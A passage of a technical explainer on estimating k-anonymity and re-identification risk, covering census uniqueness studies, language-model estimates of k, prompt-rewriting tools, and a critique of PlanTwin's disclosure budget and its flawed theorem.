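4. **Merge categories or withhold the record.** If the class is too small, use broader categories or leave out a field, and count again. If no useful description reaches k, keep the record on the local machine.

Suppose the firm with ten files wants k = 3. As before, it can shorten the records of the three old files to "old" to achieve this. The planner still gets full records of the seven recent files, and average success falls from 40 to 30 per cent.

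The firm must shorten all three records. If it sent full records for the two old documents and only "old" for vpn.conf, an operator who knew the rule would realise that the short record belonged to a file too unusual to describe in full, and would identify vpn.conf, even though a simple search of the folder would find three old files. A class should include only the objects for which the software would have sent exactly the same record, with the same fields missing.

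Yu and colleagues' definition counts every object that agrees on the disclosed fields, regardless of why the software disclosed those fields and not others. PlanTwin's limits on disclosure can vary with an object's type and sensitivity, so a missing field may hint at either one, and the true anonymity set may be smaller than the definition suggests.

The count should be quick. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the last three stages and the gatekeeper together took less than a millisecond per task. Extraction with a local language model was much slower, averaging 13 to 34 seconds per task, and a full count also needs records for files the task doesn't use. The firm could prepare those records in advance and update them when files change, or use the fixed extraction rules, which also took less than a millisecond.

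If the record for vpn.conf is withheld, the planner cannot schedule a password change for that file, so the local software or the user has to handle it. The record can instead be sent with every field at its broadest level, which reveals only that another object exists. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data* (2025) uses a definition of k-anonymity that treats such records as outliers and allows fewer than k of them. That exception is risky when the operator has a listing of the folder. If the other nine records account for nine of the ten files, the fully generalised record can belong only to the tenth.

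## How can k be estimated when the population or the text cannot be counted?

A firm can count the objects in its own folder, but the adversary may compare a record with the population of a city or country, or with all the code on public websites, and the firm has no table of these. The firm's own count can overstate the journalist risk, because a record that is unique in the folder may have many matches elsewhere. Free text is harder to count because a prompt has no columns to group by. In these cases the data holder has to estimate k from a sample, from published statistics or with a language model.

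### Unique in the sample, common in the population

*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) describes a hypothetical health insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee, John Doe. The insurer replies that the record could belong to one of the 99,000 customers it left out.

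The strength of that defence depends on how common Doe's details are. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen person has them, and let n be the size of the population. Each of the other n − 1 people fails to match with probability 1 − p, so the chance that Doe is unique is

ξ = (1 − p)^(n − 1).

If T other people match, an adversary who picks one of the T + 1 candidates at random is right with probability 1/(T + 1). Averaging over the possible values of T gives the chance of a correct match:

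κ = [1 − (1 − p)^n] ÷ np.

Suppose the details fit one person in 20,000. There is a 95 per cent chance that none of the other 999 published records matches Doe's, so Doe's record will probably look unique. But about five other customers share the details, and an adversary who names Doe has only a 20 per cent chance of being right.

The product np is the number of people expected to fit the description. Estimates of k usually take this form, which is weaker than a guaranteed minimum:

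| People expected to fit (np) | Chance that the target is unique | Chance of a correct match | Chance that the class has fewer than five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 20% | 27% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 10% | 1% |

If p is right, 1/(np) never understates the average chance of a correct match, but it can understate the risk to individual targets. When np is 5, more than a quarter of classes have fewer than five members. A data holder who wants to be 99 per cent sure that a class has at least five members needs np to be about 10.

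### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

The best-known estimate of population uniqueness is in Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), which used summary tables from the 1990 US census. Sweeney concluded that 87 per cent of Americans (216 million of 248 million) were likely to be unique by five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The figure was 53 per cent with town or city in place of ZIP code, and 18 per cent with county.

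The tables gave the number of residents in broad age groups but not their birth dates, so Sweeney compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For people aged 19 to 24, there are 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had 4,380 or fewer residents in that age group, Sweeney counted all of them as likely to be unique; otherwise, she counted none.

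This all-or-nothing rule is crude and can overcount unique people. If 4,380 people were spread at random over 4,380 combinations, only 37 per cent of them would be unique. The rule can also undercount. The ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24, so the rule counted none of them as unique, although about a third would be if they were spread at random.

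Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used the 2000 census, which gave the number of men and women of each age in each ZIP code. Golle assumed that births fall evenly over the year and calculated how many people in each group would have a birthday to themselves. Half of Americans under 50 shared their sex, ZIP code and birth year with about 200 people or fewer. In a group of exactly 200, each person's chance of having a unique birthday is (364/365)^199, or 58 per cent. The results for the whole population were:

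| Birth information disclosed, with sex | Unique within ZIP code | Unique within county |
|---|---|---|
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |

For 1990, Golle's estimate was 61 per cent and Sweeney's was 87 per cent. Golle was not certain why they differed, but suggested that Sweeney's 1990 data grouped ages too coarsely. Much of the difference probably also comes from Sweeney's rule of counting everyone in a group below the threshold as unique.

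Counting only unique people also leaves out those in very small classes. Only 14.8 per cent of Americans were unique by county, sex and full date of birth, but 43.6 per cent were in a class of five or fewer.

### Modelling the people outside the sample

The census publishes counts by age, sex and place, but not for every combination of attributes that a medical record or survey might contain. Rocher and colleagues therefore built a statistical model in 2019 that estimates p for any combination in three steps, using only a sample of the population.

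1. **Model each attribute separately.** The sample shows how common each birth year, marital status or occupation is.
2. **Model how the attributes go together.** The program measures how strongly each pair is related and combines the results in a *Gaussian copula*, a standard way of joining separate distributions into one. Fifteen attributes have 105 pairs, far fewer than the number of possible records.
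3. **Calculate the risk for one person.** The model gives p for that person's combination, even if nobody else in the sample has it. The formulas above then give the chance that the person is unique and the chance that a match is correct.

To test the model, Rocher and colleagues made 210 populations by choosing different sets of attributes from five large datasets, including about 3 million US census records and 8.8 million records from a leaked Turkish population register. They had the full populations, so they knew the true share of unique people in each. When the model was given only 1 per cent of a population, its estimate of that share was wrong by 4.1 percentage points on average.

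The model also predicted well whether a particular person was unique. Among people to whom it assigned a probability of uniqueness above 95 per cent, an average of 6.7 per cent were not unique. An employer who ran the model could therefore often tell whether the insurer's defence was sound in a particular case.

Rocher and colleagues applied the model to William Weld, the governor whose medical record Sweeney had found. Weld was the only match on the Cambridge voter list, but not every resident was on it. Under the model, his chance of being unique was 58 per cent, and the chance that the match was correct was 77 per cent. If the medical records had also shown that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8 per cent. The model predicts that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98 per cent of people in Massachusetts unique.

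The model assumes that the sample is random, or that the publisher has supplied weights to correct for sampling bias. Hospital patients are not a random sample of a country, so Rocher and colleagues suggest training the model on census or survey data before applying it to hospital records. The copula also captures only relationships between pairs of attributes, so it might misjudge a combination that is rare only when three attributes occur together.

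*Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets* compares four other estimators by simulating an adversary who matches a sample to the population it came from, using three public datasets and three confidential clinical ones. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* uses the released records to generate an artificial population, draws an artificial sample from it, and calculates how often a match between the two would be correct. The program can count the classes in the artificial population directly because it has every record.

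### From a small matching test to a large pool

A data holder without a sample of the population may still be able to run a small matching test. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a law for predicting how the success rate will fall as the candidate pool grows. If an adversary identifies 99 per cent of targets in a pool of 100 and 80 per cent in a pool of 1,000, the law predicts about 21 per cent in a pool of 10,000.

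The model predicts an adversary's average success. When the adversary matches fixed attributes, this equals the number of classes divided by the number of objects, so the model has to predict how many new classes will appear as the pool grows. It treats the objects as arriving one at a time. Each new object either joins an existing class, with a probability that rises with the size of the class, or starts a new one.

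Two parameters describe the result. *Entropy* measures how much information the attributes carry on average, and *tail complexity* measures how much of the population belongs to rare classes. When the tail is heavy, unusual records keep appearing no matter how large the pool gets.

Privacy researchers have often estimated identifiability from entropy alone. The popular rule that 33 bits identify anyone on Earth, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, rests on the assumption that people are spread evenly over the possible records. According to Rocher and colleagues, 40 bits would identify 99 per cent of the world's population if the distribution had a light tail, but only 45 per cent if it had a heavy one. On 400 datasets of fixed attributes, entropy alone had an error of 18.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the two-parameter model.

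The test of the scaling law covered 476 success curves of three types: matching on fixed attributes, matching on a few items from a long list (such as the apps on a phone), and matching noisy data, such as faces or writing style, with machine learning. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, when the law was used to predict success in the full pool from a smaller test.

| Size of the test relative to the pool | Fixed attributes | Items from a list | Noisy data |
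|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| 1% | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| 0.1% | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 |

A firm that tested 1,000 of its own files could therefore make a reasonable prediction for a pool of 10,000 if the other files were similar, but a prediction for a million would be little better than a guess. The operator's pool may also contain other customers' files, which could have a very different mix of common and rare records. The datasets behind the law describe people, their phones and their browsers, and none contains source files or agents' records.

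The law predicts an average, so it cannot show who is exposed. For fixed attributes, Rocher and colleagues also derive a formula for the expected share of records in classes smaller than k. That share is more useful to someone who has promised a minimum class size, but it doesn't identify which records are in classes below that minimum.

### Multiplying the frequencies in a text

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for advice and mentions being a male nurse in a city of a million people, being autistic and having social anxiety. No database lists everyone with these characteristics, but published statistics may give the share of people with each one. The correct calculation multiplies conditional frequencies:

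k ≈ population × P(nurse) × P(man, given nurse) × P(autistic, given male nurse) × P(social anxiety, given all of these).

A careless calculation treats the characteristics as independent and uses each one's share of the whole population. The figures below are invented, except the two rates of social anxiety, which come from an example discussed later.

| Detail added | Share of everyone | k assuming independence | Share of those who fit so far | k with conditional shares |
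|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | – | 1,000,000 | – | 1,000,000 |
| Nurse | 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Man | 50% | 5,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Autistic | 2% | 100 | 2% | 20 |
| Social anxiety | 10% | 10 | 50% | 10 |

Before the message mentions social anxiety, assuming independence gives a k of 100, but the true figure is 20. The estimate is too high because men are much rarer among nurses than in the population, so the user seems safer than he is.

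Social anxiety has the opposite effect, because it is much more common among autistic people. If the message had mentioned only the city, autism and social anxiety, assuming independence would have given a k of 2,000 when the true figure was 10,000. In the full message, the two errors happen to cancel out.

The same mistake can occur with files. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, 1 per cent are secret containers and 80 per cent are low-sensitivity. Multiplying these shares suggests that eight objects are both, when there may be only one.

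### Asking a language model for k

*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das et al., 2025) presents BRANCH, a method that automates this calculation. It uses a language model to analyze a text in four steps.

1. It selects the personal details for which population statistics are likely to exist and puts them in a convenient order. The share of technology workers who are women, for example, is easier to find than the share of women who work in technology.
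2. It decides which earlier details affect each later one. The result is a *Bayesian network*, a map of which probabilities depend on which.
3. It turns each probability into a question, such as what percentage of a town's technology workers are mothers, and answers from its knowledge of population statistics.
4. It writes an equation that multiplies the answers by the size of the population, and a separate program calculates the result.

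Zheng and colleagues tested the method on Reddit posts and ChatGPT conversations, keeping 106 of their 220 documents for the test. Human annotators worked out a reference value of k for each document from statistics they found online, and the values ranged from 1 to about 56 million. Zheng and colleagues checked the annotators' method on 100 groups of known size and found an average error of 22 per cent.

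With OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025, BRANCH's estimates were within a factor of five of the reference value 73 per cent of the time. When the same model reasoned step by step without the network, the figure was 59 per cent. The gap was wider for texts with four or more details, at 74 versus 55 per cent. Newer models may well do better, but the comparison suggests that much of the difficulty lies in combining the statistics.

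In the errors that Zheng and colleagues analysed, about a quarter of those that o3-mini and GPT-4o made without the network came from ignoring connections between attributes. In one, the model put the rate of social anxiety for an autistic person at 10 per cent, when the rate among autistic people was 50 per cent. Another 15 per cent of the errors came from mishandling unique identifiers. In one case the model assumed that one person in 10,000 used a particular business name and estimated k at 250, although the name belonged to a single business and k was 1.

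Overestimating k is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it leads users to think they are safe when they are not. Without the network, 28 per cent of estimates were more than five times too high, including one of 2.5 million for a text that fitted only one person. With BRANCH, the share fell to 12 per cent.

Running the method several times can help identify unreliable estimates. When Zheng and colleagues ran BRANCH five times on each Reddit post with GPT-4o, the average estimate was within a factor of five for 86 per cent of the posts on which the runs largely agreed, but for only 49 per cent of the others.

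A cautious user could divide the estimate by five before relying on it. Under the earlier assumptions, a 10 per cent cap on risk with η at 5 requires a class of 46, so the user would need an estimate of at least 230. Based on the test results, roughly one estimate in eight would still be too high even after this division.

The estimate of k also depends on the size of the starting population. Zheng and colleagues count matching people worldwide, but an AI operator may know the user's country or employer from the account. The estimate also assumes an adversary who can check every detail in the text. A k of 1 may mean that a friend could recognise the writer, even if a stranger could not do so using any public database.

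*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) uses BRANCH's estimate to guide the rewriting of prompts before they go to another model. BRANCH needs only a text and returns one number, so a program can search for a wording that raises k. The search may favour wordings whose k BRANCH overestimates, so the final wording needs a separate check.

### Rewriting a prompt to fit at least five people

Grötzner and Tippe use a language model to estimate k more informally in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (*Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026). Their program sits between the user and the AI service and rewrites each prompt so that at least five real people or organisations could fit it. They chose five because El Emam and Dankar had described it as a common recommendation.

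The program removes sensitive details that the task doesn't need and replaces some names with invented ones. It also replaces specific entities with broader categories, such as "University of Oxford" with "a leading UK university". If the group still seems too small, the program deletes the detail. Finally, it checks whether the remaining details identify someone when combined.

The model judges from general knowledge whether five or more candidates would fit, without looking up statistics or multiplying frequencies. Grötzner and Tippe accept that this cannot guarantee k, because nobody can list everyone who might fit a prompt. Even if the model's estimate of five were correct on average, the earlier table implies that about a quarter of the groups would have fewer than five members.

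They tested the program on 127 prompts and compared it with Microsoft Presidio, a widely used filter that looks for names and familiar patterns. Of the prompts, 75 came from public collections of questions and chatbot conversations, 25 were artificial prompts full of personal data and trade secrets, and 27 were difficult cases such as long requests for career advice.

| Sensitive information | Removed by the rewriting program | Removed by Presidio |
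|---|---|---|
| Personal data stated directly | 100% | 52.6% |
| Trade secrets stated directly | 97.6% | 28.8% |
| Trade secrets revealed by context | 89.9% | 3.1% |

On the 27 difficult prompts, the rewriting program's success rate for personal data fell to 81.6 per cent.

These rates are based on whether each rewritten prompt was judged to still contain sensitive information. Nobody counted the people who fitted each prompt, so the rates do not measure how often a group reached five. A human expert and five runs of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the judgments, and a second expert reviewed their disagreements. Gemini had also rewritten the prompts, so it might have missed the same problems twice, although the human checks reduce that risk.

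In one failure, the prompt described a doctoral student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity and had a particular publication history. The human raters could not agree whether this description fitted one person or more than five. The model estimated at least five and left the details in. Multiplying the frequencies of these details would have shown which figure the raters disagreed about, though it would not have settled the disagreement.

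Broader categories can also make a prompt useless. One user asked about an error code in a photo-editing program. The rewriting program replaced the product's name with an invented one, so the AI service could not tell what the code meant. Rewriting badly damaged the answer for 18 per cent of the 127 prompts, compared with 22 per cent for Presidio.

The judgement has to happen on a machine the user trusts, because the original prompt contains everything the user wants to hide. Grötzner and Tippe used Gemini, a cloud model, in place of a capable local model. The local models they tried in 2025, which had up to 12 billion parameters, could not reliably recognise sensitive details revealed by context. Their results show what a strong model can do with these instructions, and a user with an ordinary laptop might get much less protection.

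## What happens to the bound as more fields are disclosed over repeated exchanges?

Each new field can split the target's equivalence class, so a class that is large at the start of a session may be small by the end. PlanTwin's disclosure budget is meant to limit this shrinkage. Yu and colleagues give a theorem relating the budget to the size of the class, but its proof contains an error, and the theorem is false for rare objects. A weaker result about the average object holds.

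### How the budget works

PlanTwin's gatekeeper charges a fixed cost for each field it reveals about an object:

| Field | Cost | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.5 | many objects share a kind |
| Freshness | 0.5 | the categories are coarse |
| Usability tag (each) | 0.5 | describes a function, so less identifying |
| Sensitivity | 1.0 | matters for policy |
| Content tag (each) | 1.0 | hints at the contents |
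| Semantic class | 2.0 | more specific |
| Link to another object (each) | 3.0 | structure is highly identifying |

Each object's total accumulates over the whole conversation, and sending a field again does not add to it. The cap on the total can depend on the object's type and sensitivity. If a request would push the total over the cap, the gatekeeper either refuses or answers without the new fields.

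The requirements document in the earlier sample has a kind, a freshness level, a sensitivity level, a semantic class, three content tags and two usability tags. Disclosing them all would cost 8.0. PlanTwin starts with the kind alone and releases other fields when an operation needs them. Under a cap of 5, the planner could learn the kind, freshness, sensitivity, semantic class and one content tag, which together cost exactly 5.0. The gatekeeper would refuse a second content tag. (The cap of 5 is an illustration, as Yu and colleagues don't state the caps they used.)

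### The theorem and a counterexample

Theorem 3 uses τ for the cap. It assumes that each field costs at least ln b, where b is the largest number of different values that the field takes within any class. It then promises that

final class size ≥ starting class size × e^(−τ).

If the planner has seen nothing yet, the starting class is every object in the user's environment.

The proof proceeds one field at a time. A field with b values splits a class into at most b parts, so, according to the proof, the target's part contains at least 1/b of the members. The field's cost is at least ln b, so the class shrinks by a factor of at most e^cost. Over several fields these factors multiply, so the costs add, and their sum can't exceed τ.

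The claim about the target's part is mistaken. The *largest* part must contain at least 1/b of the members, because otherwise the parts would not add up to the whole class. But the target may be in a smaller part.

Suppose a firm has 99 documents and one secret container, and the gatekeeper reveals the target's kind. Only two kinds occur, so b is 2. Let the cost and the cap both be ln 2, or about 0.69, which satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The theorem guarantees a class of at least 100 ÷ 2 = 50. The documents form a class of 99, but the secret container is alone in its class, so a recipient with a list of the firm's files can identify it with certainty.

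The example meets every assumption, so the theorem itself is false. Yu and colleagues make the error in the preprint and keep the same step in the appendix of the accepted journal version. The error also matters for PlanTwin's main guarantee, because Theorem 1, which gives the (k,δ) bound, takes k as given, and Theorem 3 was supposed to show how the budget keeps k from falling too far.

One repair is to set the charge by the value's rarity. Revealing a value that applies to a share s of the current class shrinks the class by a factor of exactly 1/s, so the charge should be ln(1/s). In the example, the charge would be 0.01 for revealing "document" and 4.61 for revealing "secret container". With these charges, the promised inequality holds for every object. However, the charge depends on the value the gatekeeper is trying to hide, so a refusal could give the value away. To avoid this, the gatekeeper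 could charge every object for the rarest value, but then revealing the kind alone would use up most of a cap of 5. Both repairs require counting the objects that share each value, and a firm that does this can check k directly.

### What the budget does guarantee

The number of classes obeys the limit that Theorem 3 wrongly applies to the size of each class. If the planner sees the same fields for every object, the first field splits the starting class into at most b₁ parts, the second splits each of those into at most b₂, and so on. The number of final classes is therefore at most b₁ × b₂ × …, which is at most e^τ if every field costs at least ln b. Average success is the number of classes divided by the number of objects, so for a target drawn at random from the starting class, with no further side information,

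average success ≤ e^τ ÷ starting class size.

In the example, the limit and the average success rate are both 2/100, or 2 per cent. An adversary identifies a given document with a probability of about 1 per cent but always identifies the secret container.

The same limit applies if the planner chooses each request after seeing earlier answers, as long as the gatekeeper's decisions depend only on what the planner has already seen. The possible conversations form a tree, with a branch for each answer. If the trunk has a weight of 1 and the weight is divided equally at every fork, the weights at the ends add up to 1. A fork with m branches adds ln m to a path's total, so a path with a total of at most τ ends with a weight of at least e^(−τ). If every path stays within this limit, the tree has at most e^τ ends.

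The number of classes also limits how many objects can be badly exposed. A class smaller than k has at most k − 1 members, so at most (k − 1)e^τ objects can be in such classes. With a cap of 3, e^τ is about 20. For a firm with 1,000 objects, an attacker's average success rate would then be at most 2 per cent, and at most 80 objects could be in classes smaller than five. The firm can't tell from the formula which objects these are, but they are likely to include rare ones, such as files containing passwords.

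### Are the costs high enough?

Even the average bound requires each field's cost to be at least ln b, and most of PlanTwin's costs are lower. The table assumes that every permitted value occurs somewhere in the environment and, as before, that there are 20 semantic classes.

| Field | Cost charged | Permitted values | Cost required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.5 | 6 | 1.79 |
| Freshness | 0.5 | 3 | 1.10 |
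| Usability tag | 0.5 | 2 (present or absent) | 0.69 |
| Sensitivity | 1.0 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Content tag | 1.0 | 2 (present or absent) | 0.69 |
| Semantic class | 2.0 | 20 | 3.00 |

Only the content tag has a high enough cost. A cost of 0.5 is too low for any field with two or more possible values, because ln 2 is about 0.69. The kind's cost would be high enough only if every object were of the same kind, in which case revealing it would tell the planner nothing. The semantic class's cost of 2.0 is enough for at most seven classes. The theorem doesn't cover links.

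The required costs change the guarantee substantially. The five fields that total 5.0 under PlanTwin's costs would total 7.68 under the required ones. These fields can form 6 × 3 × 3 × 20 × 2 = 2,160 combinations, but a total of 5.0 accounts for only e^5, or about 148.

Even if the theorem were true and the field weights were right, guaranteeing k = 5 with a cap of 5 would require a starting class of 5 × e^5, or about 742 objects. At the required weights, the same five fields would need 5 × 2,160 = 10,800 objects. Disclosing all the weighted fields of the requirements document, at PlanTwin's total of 8.0, would need almost 15,000. Many project folders are much smaller, so the theorem would guarantee nothing useful for them.

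In the journal version, Yu and colleagues describe the cost model as a heuristic rather than a formal bound. This is consistent with the figures above, but it means the theorems about the budget don't apply to the prototype they tested.

### Disclosures that cost nothing

The cost table doesn't list an object's size or the extraction program's confidence score. If both can be disclosed at zero cost, size alone can split every class into three.

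The gatekeeper also adds to the disclosure total for each tag it reveals. But a list of the tags an object has also shows the planner which tags it lacks. With ten possible tags, the list can split a class into 1,024 parts, so it should add ln(1,024) ≈ 6.93 to the total. Counting only the listed tags would add nothing for an object with no tags.

Values can also change during a long session. The total depends only on which fields the planner has seen, so a new value in a field it has already seen adds nothing. In the folder of ten files, export.py was last edited 21 days ago, and "recent" covers the last 30 days. If the operator sees the file's record every day and the file isn't edited again, the record will change from "recent" to "old" about ten days from now. The operator can then work out the date of the last edit. The category was meant to hide this date, which is different for every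 file in the folder.

The caps apply to each object separately. Together with a limit on requests per turn, they restrict how much a planner can learn about one object. But the planner can stay below every cap by spreading its requests over many objects, and Yu and colleagues accept that it could still combine what it learns. For example, an operator with the folder listing could ask about nine of the ten files and work out the remaining one by elimination, without making any requests that count toward that file's cap.

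### Budget experiments

Yu and colleagues tested how the budget affects planning. In separate tasks with fresh budgets, four cloud planners used an average of 58 to 62 per cent of the caps. The narrow range suggests that the gatekeeper's rules determine how much of the budget is used, much more than the choice of planner does.

They then varied the caps. Plan quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 at a quarter of the default cap, 0.64 at half, and 0.80 at both three quarters and the default. At one and a half times the default it was 0.78, a difference they attributed to chance. Between three quarters and one and a half times the default, the share of the cap that the planner used fell from 78 to 47 per cent. But because the caps doubled over that range, total disclosure rose by about a fifth, with no improvement in the plans.

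A tighter cap therefore looks like an easy improvement. If the default τ were 5, reducing it by a quarter, to 3.75, would lower e^τ from 148 to 43.

In the longest test, the gatekeeper kept its running totals through 58 consecutive tasks. The budgets ran out in all ten domains, and the gatekeeper shut eight objects out entirely. Average plan quality fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but the changes varied widely by domain. Coding tasks fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and data-pipeline tasks from 1.00 to 0.83, because they kept returning to the same objects. Document and security tasks improved, which Yu and colleagues attribute to information left over from earlier tasks.

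Yu and colleagues present this run as consistent with Theorem 3. It shows that the gatekeeper enforces the caps and that none of the planted secrets reached the planner, but nobody measured the size of the classes, so it doesn't show that they stayed large. The matching experiment, in which an adversary identified 94 per cent of targets from their full records, had no budget, and Yu and colleagues did not repeat it with one.

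In the journal version, Yu and colleagues also tested three other sets of costs, adjusting the caps so that the gatekeeper would approve about the same share of requests on a sample of 12 tasks. They had predicted that plan quality would change by less than five percentage points.

| Costs | Plan quality | Share of cap used |
|---|---|---|
| Published costs | 0.81 | 62% |
| All fields equal | 0.66 | 56% |
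| Identifying fields doubled, structural fields halved | 0.67 | 46% |
| Structural fields doubled, identifying fields halved | 0.73 | 41% |

The prediction failed in all three cases. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the published costs and say that other costs would not change the privacy properties. That is true of the property they measured, whether planted secrets reach the planner, but not of re-identification, because changing the costs changes which fields are released. None of the three lists met the theorem's requirement that each field cost at least ln b, so we don't know how costs that do meet it would affect plan quality, though these results suggest the effect could be substantial.

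The available operations also affect how quickly the budget runs out. One PlanTwin operation compares two objects and reports which fields differ. In a small pilot with five tasks per version, Yu and colleagues split it into two narrower operations. Plan quality rose by 0.6 percentage points, but the planner tended to call both operations, and the share of the budget it used rose by 12 percentage points. They argue that a very coarse operation can also lead to more requests, because if the comparison returned only "consistent" or "inconsistent", the planner would follow every "inconsistent" with another request to find out why.

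### Does a refusal reveal anything?

PlanTwin does not count a refused request as a disclosure, on the grounds that a refusal releases no new information. Research on statistical databases shows that a refusal can release information. Such a database may refuse a question if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal someone's private value.

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum, and the database answers 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the database refuses. If the largest were more than 5, the database could have answered safely, because the user would not know which of the three it was. It had to refuse only if the largest was exactly 5. Since the sum is 15, the refusal reveals that all three numbers are 5.

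Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed refusing only when the user could have predicted the refusal from the questions and earlier answers alone, so that the refusal reveals nothing. In the example, the database would have to refuse to give the largest number after giving the sum, whatever the three numbers were, so it would refuse many questions that it could have answered safely. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes another way to avoid leaks through refusals for sums, maximums, minimums and some other statistics.

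PlanTwin would meet this standard if every object had the same cap and every request added a fixed amount to the object's total, because the planner could then predict each refusal by adding up the amounts itself. But PlanTwin's caps can depend on sensitivity. Suppose ordinary objects have a cap of 5 and highly sensitive ones a cap of 3. The planner has received an object's kind, freshness and semantic class, for a total of 3.0, and requests a content tag that would add 1.0. The gatekeeper will refuse only if the object is highly sensitive. If the planner has the caps, or has inferred them from earlier refusals, it can work out the object's sensitivity from the response, and this disclosure isn't counted in the total. If only one member of the class is highly sensitive, the refusal also singles it out.

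Deducting from the budget for each tag creates the same problem. If an object has 2.0 left in its budget and the gatekeeper refuses to send its list of content tags, the list must contain at least three tags.

The gatekeeper could avoid both leaks by basing its decisions only on what the planner has already seen. It would have to apply the lower cap until it discloses an object's sensitivity, and deduct the amount for the longest possible list of tags for every object. Both changes would leave the planner with less information about ordinary files. Deducting more for rarer values is also risky, because the decision then depends on a value the planner hasn't seen. With 4 left in the budget, the gatekeeper could reveal "document", which uses 0.01, but would have to refuse to reveal "secret container", which uses 4.61, and the planner could infer the value from the refusal.

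### Linking one session to the next

PlanTwin's random labels change with every session, so an operator who wants to link two sessions has to compare the other fields. Theorem 2 concerns the fields that both sessions disclose. Suppose these fields can form N equally common combinations of values. Two records of the same object always agree, while records of two objects drawn independently agree with probability 1/N. An adversary is therefore at most N times as likely to declare a match when the records describe the same object as when they describe two independently drawn objects. Yu and colleagues write this limit as ε = ln N.

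They also show that ε is at most τ if the costs are high enough. One inequality in that step is reversed, but the conclusion is still correct because the shared fields split the objects into N parts, one for each combination, and N can be at most e^τ.

If Thursday's object is equally likely to be any object in the environment, the chance that two matching records describe the same object is 1/c, where c is the size of the class on the shared fields. With 1,000 objects and 20 equally common combinations of values in those fields, c is 50 and the chance is 2 per cent. In practice it will often be higher, because people tend to work on the same files for several days.

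If both sessions reveal only the kind, Theorem 2 would give a ratio of 2 for equally common kinds, but the ratio for the secret container is 100. This still understates the risk. The ratio is finite only because the theorem's two "different" objects are drawn independently and can be the same object. There is only one secret container, so an operator who knows this and sees a secret container on both days can be certain that it is the same object.

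Two sessions that share no fields can still be linked through their visible attributes if the fields are not independent, although Yu and colleagues say this is impossible. Suppose Monday's session reveals that an object is a secret container, and Thursday's reveals only that an object is highly sensitive. If the container is the firm's only highly sensitive object, both records describe the same object. PlanTwin always discloses an object's kind, so its sessions share at least one field.

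Once the operator has linked two sessions, it can combine their fields. PlanTwin's published procedure starts each object's total at zero, and Yu and colleagues did not test budgets that carry over between sessions. If the total restarts with each session, two linked sessions can reveal up to 2τ worth of fields. With τ = 5, the limit on the number of classes rises from 148 to about 22,000.

### Combining separate releases

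Two releases can each be k-anonymous and still identify someone when an adversary combines them. Suppose the agent tells one AI service only whether each file in the folder of ten is recent or old. Seven files are recent and three are old, so this release is 3-anonymous. It tells a second service only whether each file contains anything sensitive. Four do and six don't, so that release is 4-anonymous. But vpn.conf is the only old file with sensitive contents. If the same company owns both services and can tell that an "old" record and a "sensitive" record describe the same file, it can identify vpn.conf.

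Larger classes also shrink quickly. Suppose a firm has 1,000 files and makes several releases that group them in unrelated ways, with 50 files in every class. After two releases, an average of about 2.4 other files match the target in both. After three, the average falls to about 0.1, so the target will usually be alone.

Ganta and colleagues studied this problem with medical and census data. In their example, two hospitals in the same city publish patient records. Alice's employer knows her age and ZIP code and that she has visited both hospitals. The first hospital's table is 4-anonymous, and the four patients who match her age and ZIP code have AIDS, heart disease or a viral infection. The second hospital's table is 6-anonymous, and the six who match have AIDS, tuberculosis, flu or cancer. AIDS is the only diagnosis on both lists, so the employer learns that Alice has it.

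The attack works only if the tables show each group member's exact disease and the employer can tell which group Alice is in. Ganta and colleagues assumed the second condition in their experiments. For one common way of forming groups, they found that a simple guess identified the right group for about 70 per cent of people.

The attack was tested on two census databases. Two samples with 5,000 people in common were drawn from each database and anonymised separately with k = 5. Occupation was treated as the private value.

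| Database | People | Possible occupations | Only one occupation left | Four or fewer left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 14 | about 12% | over 60% |
| IPUMS | 70,187 | 247 | about 60% | about 95% |

The attack was less effective with larger values of k, because larger groups have more occupations in common. Using three or four releases instead of two made it considerably more effective when k was small, but not when k was large.

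Stricter versions of k-anonymity reduced the number of people exposed but still left many vulnerable. *ℓ-diversity* requires every group to contain a good mix of private values, which in the simplest version means at least ℓ different ones. *t-closeness* requires the mix in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. Both needed much larger groups. In the IPUMS data with k = 10, the average group had 45 people under k-anonymity, about 450 under ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 5, and nearly 1,300 under t-closeness with t = 0.4.

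ℓ-diversity can fail completely in the worst case, as Rameshwar (2025), in *(ℓ, δ)-Diversity*, shows. Suppose there are 11 possible diseases and two tables each list six for Alice's group. The two lists must share at least one disease, but they need not share more, so the combination may reveal her diagnosis exactly. If each table listed eight, at least five would be on both lists. With more tables, each list has to be longer to give the same protection.

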